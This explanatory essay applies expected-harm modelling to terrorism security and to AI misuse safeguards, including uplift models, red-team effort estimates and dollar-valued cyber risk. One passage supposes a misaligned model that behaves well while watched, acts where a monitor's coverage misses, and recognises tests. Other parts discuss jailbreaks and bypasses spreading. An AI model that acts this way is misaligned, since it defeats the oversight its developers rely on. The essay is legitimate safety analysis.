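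The marshals' 1.67% covers only hijackings that they would stop in the air, but they might also deter hijackers from boarding. The other measures already remove 83.33% of the risk, which leaves 50 deaths a year. Even if marshals prevented all of these through deterrence, they would cost $18 million per life saved. If the checks before boarding did nothing, marshals could cost $9 million per life saved, just inside the limit, but the doors would then cost only $400,000.

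The ranking is therefore very hard to overturn. In a later paper, Stewart and Mueller again found that marshals failed a cost-benefit test, while police work and sniffer dogs passed. According to Ohio State University's Mershon Center, they estimated in their book on airline security that marshals remove only 0.2% of the risk of an attack and cost more than $1 billion a year.

All these calculations assume that the hijackers do not know which flights carry marshals. If they could find out, they would choose a flight without marshals, and the marshals would stop nobody. The doors do not depend on secrecy because every airliner has one. A determined group could still give up hijacking and plant a bomb, and a cockpit door does little against a bomb. Stewart and Mueller left such attacks out of their comparison.

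### Metal detectors and kidnappings

A safeguard displaces attackers if they switch to another target or method, and deters them if they give up because the attack now looks too difficult, too costly or too likely to fail. Sandler (2003) writes in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* that terrorists often strike elsewhere when the authorities concentrate on a likely venue. In 2000, for example, none of the 200 international terrorist attacks on American interests took place on American soil. Sandler took such figures as a sign that the United States had pushed attacks abroad without making its people and property safe.

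The best-known evidence of displacement comes from the metal detectors that American airports installed in 1973. A 1978 study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings in the three years after they were installed. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, by Enders and Sandler, also examined other kinds of attack, using quarterly counts of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model that allows each kind of attack to affect the others over time. Hijackings fell after the detectors arrived, but assassinations, kidnappings and sieges with hostages rose. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complex operations such as kidnappings.

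*The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), pooled five studies of airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, reports totals of about 6.25 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The two changes together were not statistically significant.

The five studies provide less evidence than their number suggests, because four of them used data from 1968 to 1988 and so largely describe the same events. Lum and colleagues found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations of any counter-terrorism programme among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism. A measure may also have a real benefit even when the result is not statistically significant, particularly since a count of incidents treats a kidnapping and the hijacking of a full airliner as equal. Counting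 incidents can also overstate a benefit. Sandler concluded that when terrorists turned from guarded buildings to people, there may have been fewer incidents but more human suffering, according to an article by the US National Science Foundation.

Displacement is not inevitable either. In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, Hsu and Apel (2015) studied groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors. They found both displacement and its opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which attacks also fall where nobody has added protection.

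An analyst who counts only hijackings will miss all of this. The full calculation is:

**net benefit = harm averted on the guarded path − harm added on other paths**

If attackers switch to bombings that kill 25 people a year, half the 50 that the doors save, the doors cost $1.6 million per life saved instead of $800,000. They stay within the $10 million limit until the bombings kill 46 people a year. If the bombings kill more than 50, the doors lead to more deaths than they prevent. The marshals guard against the same hijackings, so displacement would probably reduce their benefit too and leave the ranking unchanged. A comparison between cockpit doors and barriers outside a stadium would be much less reliable, because hijackers kept out of cockpits might attack the stadium instead.

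Deterrence causes the opposite error if an analyst counts only the attacks that a safeguard stops. Air marshals had made 59 arrests by the time of Stewart and Mueller's report, none related to terrorism. We would expect no terrorism arrests whether the marshals were useless or had frightened every hijacker away. Counting attempted hijackings would capture some of the deterrence, but attempts would fall whether terrorists had given up or moved to another target.

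### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which is responsible for both terrorism and natural disasters, has often used a formula with the same structure as expected harm:

**risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence**

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the harm it then does. The formula has a long record in flood control, as the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains. Engineers estimate how often a river reaches a certain flow, how likely the levee is to fail, and how much damage the water would do. The river does not look for the weakest levee. (People do react, though: a better levee encourages building on the flood plain, which increases the damage when it fails.)

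In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised several objections to using the formula for terrorism, including that it ignores correlations among its three terms. Suppose a guard is away one day in ten, and an attack can succeed only on those days, when it would kill 100 people. If an attacker strikes once a year, the formula gives 1 × 0.1 × 100 = 10 deaths. But an attacker who watches the gate will wait until the guard is away and kill 100, ten times the formula's answer, even though 10% is the correct average vulnerability.

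Cox also objected that risks calculated this way cannot be added together. If one bomber is choosing between two railway stations and would kill 50 people at either, the total risk is 50 deaths. Protecting one station may leave the total unchanged, because the bomber can go to the other. A list of risk scores therefore does not show where to spend money. Cox also considered the numbers subjective and ambiguous, since the probability of an attack depends on what the terrorist wants and has learned.

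An estimate can even become wrong because attackers know about it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, which the government will have prepared for, and the bottom two, which are probably too difficult, and chooses the middle one. The attacks ranked most likely therefore never happen, whatever order the experts choose.

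### Hurricanes and terrorists on one scale

DHS wanted to compare all the dangers it dealt with, and Congress asked for an outside review of the department's methods. A National Research Council committee examined six of DHS's models and processes. It judged the models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art, because they used extensive data and researchers had checked them against real events. It found the other methods inadequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid or reliable. The committee concluded that terrorism and natural disasters "cannot be combined in one meaningful indicator of risk".

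One reason was that a terrorist can adapt, so the chance of a successful attack changes as information and goals change. Another was that the social effects of terrorism are hard to analyse. The committee accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to organise information, but said that DHS should not multiply them when they depend on one another.

It also objected to the department's false precision. In one presentation, security improvements in an imaginary version of central Chicago raised a protection score from 52.48 to 68.78, which the department described as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. Nobody could tell whether that meant 31% fewer deaths or 31% less damage. If each score could be wrong by 20%, the true figures might be 63 before the improvements and 55 after, which would mean security had worsened. In the formula for some grants, the department had set vulnerability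 to 1 for every applicant because it lacked the staff to assess them all, so population determined most of the result.

The committee was more optimistic about comparing ways to reduce risk than about comparing the risks themselves. More laboratories and trained public-health staff, for example, help against both a biological attack and a natural epidemic. If one such investment does more than another against both dangers at the same cost, a government can choose it without deciding how many epidemics equal one attack. It would still need a common measure if one option were better against epidemics and the other against attacks. DHS kept trying to set priorities across hazards and, according to Domestic Preparedness, asked the research organisation RAND in 2016 to assess natural and man-made dangers together.

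### Modelling the attacker

Cox proposed replacing the formula with a model of both the attacker and the defender. For each possible defence, the analyst works out the attacker's best response and the resulting harm, then picks the defence that leaves the least harm. The model accounts for displacement because the attacker can change targets. The National Research Council likewise recommended that DHS explore game theory and models of attackers and defenders.

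Such a model requires much more information than the formula. The analyst has to know what the attacker wants, which attacks they can carry out, how long they will wait for a good opportunity, and what they can learn before choosing an attack. Brown and Cox show how much this last factor can matter.

In their example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The government can defend heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting them to 200,000. A conventional analysis favors defending heavily against B because it assumes the attacker will choose the plan more likely to succeed. Defending against both is better if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work and tries A if it won't. It then saves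 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending heavily against B. The same method gives the expected deaths under other assumptions.

| What the attacker can learn beforehand | Expected deaths if the government defends B heavily | Expected deaths if it defends both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work, choosing A if both will | 342,000 | 144,000 |

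The best defence changes between the first two rows, although the plans, their initial chances of success and the government's budget are the same.

Barry Ezell, who with colleagues had defended the formula as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have. They recommend robust optimisation, which means listing the probabilities that might be true and choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. In this example, that defence is to defend both plans lightly, which limits expected deaths to 144,000, compared with 342,000 for defending only B. However, it adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker turns out to know nothing useful.

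This approach improves the ranking more than the metric. The figure of 144,000 is the worst result among the cases someone thought to include, so it is not comparable with an average such as Stewart and Mueller's 300 deaths a year. Analysts can also disagree about which cases to include, and one far-fetched case may determine the answer.

### Human misusers and misaligned models

AI developers face two adversaries that could adapt in these ways. One is a person who wants to misuse a model. If a safeguard blocks their request, they may reword it, turn to another company's model, or give up because it takes too much effort. The developer's records may look the same in the last two cases, but only giving up removes the danger to the public. Two safeguards against the same kind of request are easier to compare, as the doors and the marshals were, because displacement is likely to affect both.

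The other adversary would be a model that pursues its own ends against its developer's wishes. Like a patient attacker, it might behave well until it had a good chance of success. Suppose a monitor covers 95% of the model's activity and catches all the misbehaviour there. It will catch 95% of misbehaviour that occurs at random, but it may catch none if the model can tell which 5% goes unwatched. Airport security staff cannot rehearse with real hijackers, but developers can put the same model in thousands of staged situations and see what it does. The results will mislead them if the model recognises the tests.

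## A safety case that turns misuse safeguards into expected harm

People can often get around a safeguard eventually, but it still prevents harm if they run out of time or patience first. The time and effort that safeguards add for a would-be misuser can therefore serve as a common unit. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, using a monitor to block them, banning suspicious accounts and checking who may open an account all add time and effort. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a paper from May 2025, measures safeguards in this unit and converts the result into expected harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, wrote it with Redwood Research, MATS (both AI safety research organisations) and MIT. The paper is probably the most direct attempt so far to put different kinds of AI safeguards on one scale.

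A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. In the 2025 example, an imaginary developer argues that its AI assistant will not raise the risk of a certain kind of disaster above a limit set in advance. The argument has three main claims:

- The assistant could push the risk above the limit in only one way, by helping novices to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.
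- With the safeguards on, and with rules for responding to trouble, this risk stays below the limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use.

Most of the mathematics supports the middle claim. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the aim was to connect safeguard test results to decisions about releasing a model.

### The uplift model

Uplift is the harm, or ability to do harm, that an AI model adds to what people could do without it. To estimate it, the paper compares three situations: no assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and an assistant with them. For each situation, a curve gives the chance that an attempt succeeds, given the time spent on it. Experts on the threat draw the first curve, and use tests of the assistant's dangerous abilities to draw the second. The third curve is the second with the time spent getting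 past the safeguards added to each attempt.

In each situation, the expected harm is:

**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the harm from each success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long people persist. The integral is the average chance of success. The uplift is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant.

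A second equation produces the third curve:

**p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)**

With an unrestricted assistant, a misuser who makes *Q* requests a day takes *r/Q* days to get the *r* answers they need. The safeguards add *E(r)* days, so the misuser reaches the same chance of success later.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is one attempt a year and a successful attempt kills 10,000 people. The safeguards make a day of ordinary work take three days, so someone who spends 90 days makes only 30 days' progress.

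| Days spent on the attempt | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with no safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 | 30% | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 270 | 10% | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Average chance | | 0.13% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 13 | 410 | 80 |

The unrestricted assistant has an uplift of 397 deaths a year and the safeguarded one has an uplift of 67, so the safeguards avert 330 deaths a year. The developer can compare the remaining 67 deaths a year with its limit.

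It can also compare individual safeguards. Suppose half a day of the two-day delay comes from replacing banned accounts, and the rest from refusals and monitoring. Suppose also that the chance of success with no safeguards is zero up to day 14 and then rises linearly between the points in the table. Without the bans, expected deaths would be 107 a year, so the bans avert 27. If the bans were the only safeguard, the same half-day would avert about 172. Although the hours of effort add up in this example, the deaths averted do not, because the number each safeguard averts depends on which others are already in place.

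The second equation also needs a lower limit of zero on uplift, which the paper does not include. If the safeguards slowed work ninefold, the formula would give 10 deaths a year, three fewer than with no assistant. A sensible misuser would stop using such an unhelpful assistant, so the uplift should be zero.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports real-world estimates of similar risks from a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, and fell to 0.4% if developers also adopted safeguards and governments required screening of orders for synthetic DNA. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, those figures correspond to 300, 1,500 and 400 expected deaths a year. They do not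 separate the effect of the AI safeguards from the effect of the screening.

One ability in the survey was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected this after 2030, but the researchers found that models had already done it. The uplift model depends on judgements from similar experts about how often people will try, how long they will persist and how much harm they will do.

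### Measuring the effort

The figure for effort comes from a red team, a group the developer pays to try to get past its safeguards. The developer prepares a set of requests like those a misuser would make, or less dangerous substitutes. The testers try to get useful answers, and a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the unrestricted assistant would have given. The resulting curve shows how much time the testers needed for each number of successful requests.

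The testers face refusals and monitoring together, while the developer fixes the weaknesses they expose. If one weakness defeats two safeguards, the testers spend time finding it only once, and the curve reflects that. This is an advantage over multiplying failure rates on the assumption that the safeguards are independent, as chemical companies often did. But a combined result does not show what each safeguard contributes, so the developer would have to repeat the test with one switched off to find out.

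The paper treats account bans separately. A second test estimates how much delay they cause, and the developer combines the two results. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal ways around a ban, which testers cannot try.

Paid testers may not closely resemble someone planning mass murder, so AISI and its collaborators try to ensure that any error overstates the risk. They want the developer to hire testers who are better at evading safeguards than a typical novice, give them at least as many resources as a novice would have, and pay bonuses for success. Testers should not own shares in the company, since they might then prefer not to delay a release. Testers can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real misuser needs the answers in a useful order. The developer also runs a public competition, which brings in a wider range of people.

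These choices help show that the total risk is below a limit, but they may distort a comparison. A skilled tester may get past a refusal in an hour when a novice would need a week, while both may need about the same time to replace a banned account. The test would then understate the value of refusals relative to bans, much as pessimistic guesses can distort a ranking of nuclear safety improvements. The paper does acknowledge that overly cautious evaluations that keep "crying wolf" would burden companies unnecessarily.

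The curve for the unrestricted assistant needs evidence too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with little training in biology could perform at or above expert level with a language model's help. These tasks were done on a computer, but making a pathogen also requires practical laboratory skill. The organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to language models affected laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak after seeing the results.

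The forecasters also said they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Risk need not rise in proportion to laboratory skill, because an attempt can fail at steps the trial did not test, and some people who could succeed with the model's help could have succeeded without it.

### Does effort deter people?

The uplift model assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, so it leaves out any harm that safeguards prevent by deterring people from trying. It also assumes that safeguards do not change how long anyone persists. In the model, safeguards reduce harm by slowing progress, so that some people run out of time before making enough of it.

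This makes persistence very important. In the example, the safeguards make all work take three times as long. If everyone persisted three times as long, they would make the same progress as before, and expected deaths would be delayed but return to 410 a year. If the safeguards instead persuaded half of the would-be misusers not to start, and the rest behaved as in the table, expected deaths would fall from 80 to 40. The red team's results would be the same in both cases, because they measure how hard the task is, not how people react to it.

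Deterrence may be weakest for organised groups. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A group can divide the work or pass on what one member has learned, so the time one tester needs is a poor guide to the effort each member must make. The safety case paper's example concerns novices and treats their attempts as independent. The paper acknowledges that some of its model's assumptions are false, but argues that developers can make all of them conservative.

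Another problem is that some models take much more effort to jailbreak than others. In a later report on trends in advanced AI, AISI said its experts had found universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, which the UK government described as a rise from minutes to several hours.

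Even after a 40-fold increase, several hours is very little compared with an attempt that takes months. If a misuser in the example lost a single working day and had unrestricted access afterwards, expected deaths would fall only from 410 to about 403. They would fall to near 80 only if the safeguards kept delaying the misuser, for example because the developer kept fixing weaknesses or banning accounts. AISI's figures are for experts, and novices might need far longer, but the time needed to find a first bypass is still no substitute for the whole curve.

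The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak for each model and kind of risk, and gives a lower bound where the testers found none. It reports large differences between companies and between kinds of risk. Ranking models by this cost shows which are hardest to misuse, but not how much harm each model's safeguards prevent, partly because people can switch to a model that is easier to misuse.

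### When a bypass spreads

A bypass that took one person months to find may take others a minute to copy, so the effort needed to misuse an assistant can suddenly drop to almost nothing after release. The developer in the example therefore keeps testing after release, and the red team also searches for bypasses that other people have published or are selling. If the estimated risk rises above the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

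The paper tests this deadline with a simulation in which attempts start at random times and a universal bypass suddenly appears. The risk then rises quickly and eventually levels off higher than before. With the paper's example settings, the yearly risk exceeds the limit three months after the bypass appears, so a developer who needs only one month to respond would be in time.

That depends on when the month begins. It starts when the developer identifies excessive risk, not when the bypass appears. If misusers share a bypass privately and the red team takes ten weeks to learn of it, the month would end just over three months after the bypass appeared. The simulation also assumes that a new bypass does not attract more attempts, which seems optimistic if the bypass is widely publicized.

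A misuser may also need only a few answers or a few days to cause harm. The paper leaves such fast routes for future work and calls its one-month period arbitrary. Restricting access later would not take back answers people had already obtained.

Companies can restrict access quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

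Anthropic was obeying an order, not responding to an estimate from an uplift model. Still, the episode shows that a suspension also takes the assistant away from all its harmless users, a loss the model leaves out because it measures only expected deaths from misuse. A company that ranked its options by that measure alone would always choose to release nothing.

### A moving baseline

Uplift depends on what people could do without the assistant, which changes as other models improve. AISI cites estimates that openly available models are four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. People can run open models on their own computers, where the original developer cannot monitor or ban them. If an open model became as helpful as the unrestricted assistant in the example, expected deaths would be 410 a year whether or not the developer in the example released its assistant. That developer's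 uplift would fall from 67 to zero, even though the public would be in more danger.

That may be the right answer for a company deciding whether its own release makes things worse, but it is wrong for a government that wants to know how much danger people face. Both can use the uplift model, though the government should look at total expected harm as well as the difference the release makes.

Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks treats the baseline similarly. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can discover it. In one example, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. The scale rates the jailbreak as severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool can find the flaw, but as zero today, because every scanner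 can detect the flaw.

Anthropic's scale includes the effort an attacker needs, but it does not estimate expected harm. It adds the four scores and puts the total in one of five bands, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A high score on one factor can offset a low score on another, except that a jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest rating. The uplift model multiplies its factors, so a low chance of success reduces the whole product.

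### Which interventions fit on the scale

The uplift model covers more than refusals and monitoring, though not always through the effort of evading them.

| Intervention | How the model includes it |
|---|---|
| Refusal training, monitoring and fixing weaknesses | They add time to each attempt, which the red team measures |
| Account bans and identity checks | They add the time needed to get or replace an account |
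| Removing dangerous knowledge from the assistant | It lowers the chance of success even without safeguards |
| Stronger defences in society | They lower the chance of success or the harm from each success |
| Evaluations | They supply estimates and may lead the developer to act |
| Security of the model's weights | The argument assumes that outsiders will not remove the safeguards |
| Training against misalignment | The argument assumes that misalignment does not affect this route to harm |

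The last two rows are the main gaps. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and someone who stole them could run the model without the developer's monitor or account bans. According to the paper, no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. It does not give a probability for this, so its risk model cannot compare better security for the weights with better monitoring.

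Such a comparison would be possible with an estimate of the risk from stolen weights. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals and publishes the weights, and that this would raise expected deaths in the example from 80 to 410 for that year. The risk of theft then adds 3.3 expected deaths, so security that halves its likelihood averts 1.65, far fewer than the 27 that account bans avert. But nobody can recall published weights. If the additional harm lasted for 20 years, the better security would avert 33 deaths for each year it was in place. The ranking therefore depends on the probability of theft and the duration of the harm, which red teams don't measure when they test refusals.

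Training against misalignment is harder to include because, if a model pursues its own ends, there may be no human misuser for safeguards to slow down. The paper argues that the assistant in its example cannot cause large-scale harm by itself and is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices do so. Those are reasons to leave misalignment out of this safety case, but they would not justify valuing training against it at zero in a company's overall budget.

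In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) include the paper among several attempts to quantify safety cases. They also mention a framework by Barrett and colleagues that combines evidence about threats and safeguards into an overall risk estimate. For wider coverage, their own method starts from a range of attackers, targets and methods instead of a single line of argument. They have applied it to cyberattacks, and they regard it as complementary to safety cases because a safety case can use its estimates as evidence.

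Murray and colleagues also note that simple ways of combining the claims in a safety case often make the questionable assumption that the arguments are independent. In the 2025 example, expert judgement supports the choice of a single route to harm, the requests in the test and the inputs to the uplift model. If the same experts misunderstand how a novice would work, all three could be wrong at once. AISI and its collaborators call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and recommend treating the result with caution if it depends heavily on the details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

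## Models of AI cyber risk in dollars

To cover every danger its assistant might pose, a company would need many uplift models that all use the same unit. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published a method for building such models for SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation. The method is meant to cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. They started with cyberattacks, where most of the harm is financial and there are past attacks to learn from.

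### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

The method has six steps. The example in the table is ransomware, in which criminals steal a company's data, lock its computers and demand money.

| Step | Example: ransomware against small businesses |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | A skilled criminal group breaks in through a program that faces the internet |
| 2. Split each scenario into factors | Number of groups, attacks per group, chance of success, damage per success |
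| 3. Estimate a baseline | The value of each factor if AI gave attackers no real help |
| 4. Choose risk indicators | Two benchmarks of hacking tasks |
| 5. Estimate the uplift | The value of each factor if attackers had a model with a given score |
| 6. Simulate the total | A range of possible losses per year |

The factors multiply:

**expected yearly loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

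This is the formula for expected harm, with the frequency split into the number of attackers and how often each one attacks, because AI could increase either. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into the network, running a malicious program and gaining wider permissions, as on a single branch of an event tree.

For the baseline, SaferAI used published records of attacks and had a specialist review each model. To check the review process, the team falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

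Nobody has data on how much a given benchmark score helps a criminal, so the estimates come from structured expert elicitation, a procedure for getting numbers from specialists while limiting some common biases. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) took five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them). For each task, experts imagined a model that could do it reliably but nothing harder, and estimated what each factor would be if attackers had full use of that model. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert made 50 such judgements for one scenario, then revised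 them alone after discussing the results in a workshop.

Suppose the experts estimate that attackers have a 30% chance of breaking into a network without AI, 36% with a model that can solve a medium-difficulty puzzle, and 45% with one that can solve the hardest puzzle. A developer testing a new model can then use its benchmark result to choose one of these figures without consulting the experts again. Trials that compare people with and without AI would be better evidence, but they are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested.

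In the last step, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible losses. For quantities such as damage, the average of one expert's range is:

**average = (lowest possible value + 4 × most likely value + highest possible value) ÷ 6**

If the damage is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $9 million, the average is $3 million. If the most likely figure is the same but the range is only $1 million to $3 million, the average is $2 million. The total therefore depends on the ranges people give as well as their best guesses.

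### Human experts and simulated ones

SaferAI modelled nine scenarios, from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to elite state hackers who spy on governments. It approached 43 experts, and the nine who accepted estimated values only for the scenario of ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

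For the scenario that both the human experts and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply across several factors, the increase in total risk that the experts expected was in places more than ten times the model's. It is hard to know which was closer to the truth. If the model was too cautious, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low as well.

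The human experts also disagreed among themselves, more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, which would mean that AI hinders criminals, but may have overlooked the baseline. Estimates further from the other experts' tended to come with wider ranges, though in some cases the link was very weak. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The average simulated total loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the individual results, so a minority of very high results largely determined it.

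With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for amateur email fraud. The estimated loss rose much further with a hypothetical model that could do every task in both benchmarks. No single factor drove the increase across scenarios.

In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the expected loss. The language model's stated reason was that current AI tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same, as in the example of $3 million and $2 million. Such an error does not cancel out when a company compares scenarios, because the size of the error depends on how lopsided each baseline was. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions,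 but think the models can help set priorities.

These risk models do not yet account for developers' safeguards. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI, because determined people could still get around the safeguards on leading AI models. Murray and colleagues suggest adding another factor later, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This factor should multiply only the loss that AI adds, since criminals without that access can still attack as they did before. The risk models also leave out defenders' use of AI.

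### Two release conditions in the same dollars

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do include a factor for access. They wanted a minimum threshold for extra safeguards that would apply to every leading developer, because the companies' own thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's cyber threshold describes what a model can do, Google DeepMind's describes additional harm, and Anthropic's policy had none. Expected harm in dollars gives them a common scale:

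**added harm = exposure factor × additional attacks × chance of success × harm per success**

The exposure factor depends on how a company releases its model. It is 1 for public access, where anyone can pay to use the model over the internet. It is 2 if the company publishes the weights, and close to 0 if only staff use the model. Under trusted access, the company checks who its customers are. The factor then ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who rarely pass the checks, to 0.09 for states, whose agents can pose as legitimate customers.

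The other terms start from a baseline of about $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage without AI, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This estimate, by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, draws on surveys of crime victims in Britain and the United States and includes spending on security. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

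They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. Criminals make 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords by phishing, on their figures, and AI adds 20% to that. If 12% of the additional attempts succeed and each costs the victim $10,000, the added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion. For ransomware against large companies, AI adds 5,000 attempts, 60% of them succeed, and each success costs $4 million, which gives $12 billion. The 60% comes from a test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. (Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as an indicator because the best models already solved about 93% of it.)

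Adding up all ten kinds of attack gives these totals for a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

| Attackers | Added harm with public access | Exposure factor for trusted access | Added harm with trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled criminals | $26.4 billion | 0.001 | $26 million |
| Organised fraudsters and small-business ransomware groups | $23.25 billion | 0.005 | $116 million |
| Skilled groups that attack large companies | $18 billion | 0.009 | $162 million |
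| Elite hackers and states | $0.25 billion | 0.045 to 0.09 | $12 million |
| Total | $67.9 billion | | $0.32 billion |

A change in capability fits into the same formula. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, so for a model at that level the success rate against large companies falls from 60% to 20%, while the other inputs stay the same.

| Model's capability | Public access | Trusted access |
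|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview level | $67.9 billion | $0.32 billion |
| GPT-5.5 level | $55.9 billion | $0.21 billion |

When the more capable model is publicly accessible, restricting access averts $67.6 billion a year in losses, while lowering the model's capability instead averts $12 billion. Once access is restricted, lowering capability averts only about $0.1 billion more. Safety filtering can be measured on the same scale. Public access with filtering has exposure factors of 0.45 to 0.60 and leaves $39.3 billion a year in losses.

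### The guesses behind the billions

The wide range around the $500 billion baseline does not change the ranking of public and trusted access, as with cockpit doors and air marshals. Public access adds $13.6 billion of harm with a baseline of $100 billion and $135.8 billion with a baseline of $1 trillion, and the figure for trusted access changes in the same proportion.

The exposure factors are a bigger problem. Anterola and colleagues call them "uncited author priors" and say that their evidence is weakest for the effect of release conditions. Replacing these guesses would require measuring how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often jailbreaks work, and how easily outsiders could take over an account or steal the weights. Anterola and colleagues compare each total with $1 billion, a figure from a California law, but the law applies it to damage from a single incident, not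 to a year's losses. The total for trusted access is below $1 billion but would exceed it if the true factors were a little more than three times as high.

The ranking is much more robust. The access control would avert less harm than the lower capability only if it left more than 82% of the exposure in place, compared with less than 1% in the risk model. But the ranking covers only cyber harm averted, and it doesn't account for what honest customers lose when a company restricts access, or for criminals who switch to another company's AI model.

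The $12 billion estimate for capability is less certain because it comes from ten attempts by each model. The less capable model succeeded twice, so its true success rate could plausibly be between 3% and 56%. At 56%, using it would avert only $1.2 billion. The 60% success rate from the simulated network, however, is about seven times the 8.4% found by multiplying the chances of the separate steps in SaferAI's ransomware scenario. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve this difference. Using 8.4% would lower their estimate of the harm added by skilled groups from $18 billion to $2.5 billion.

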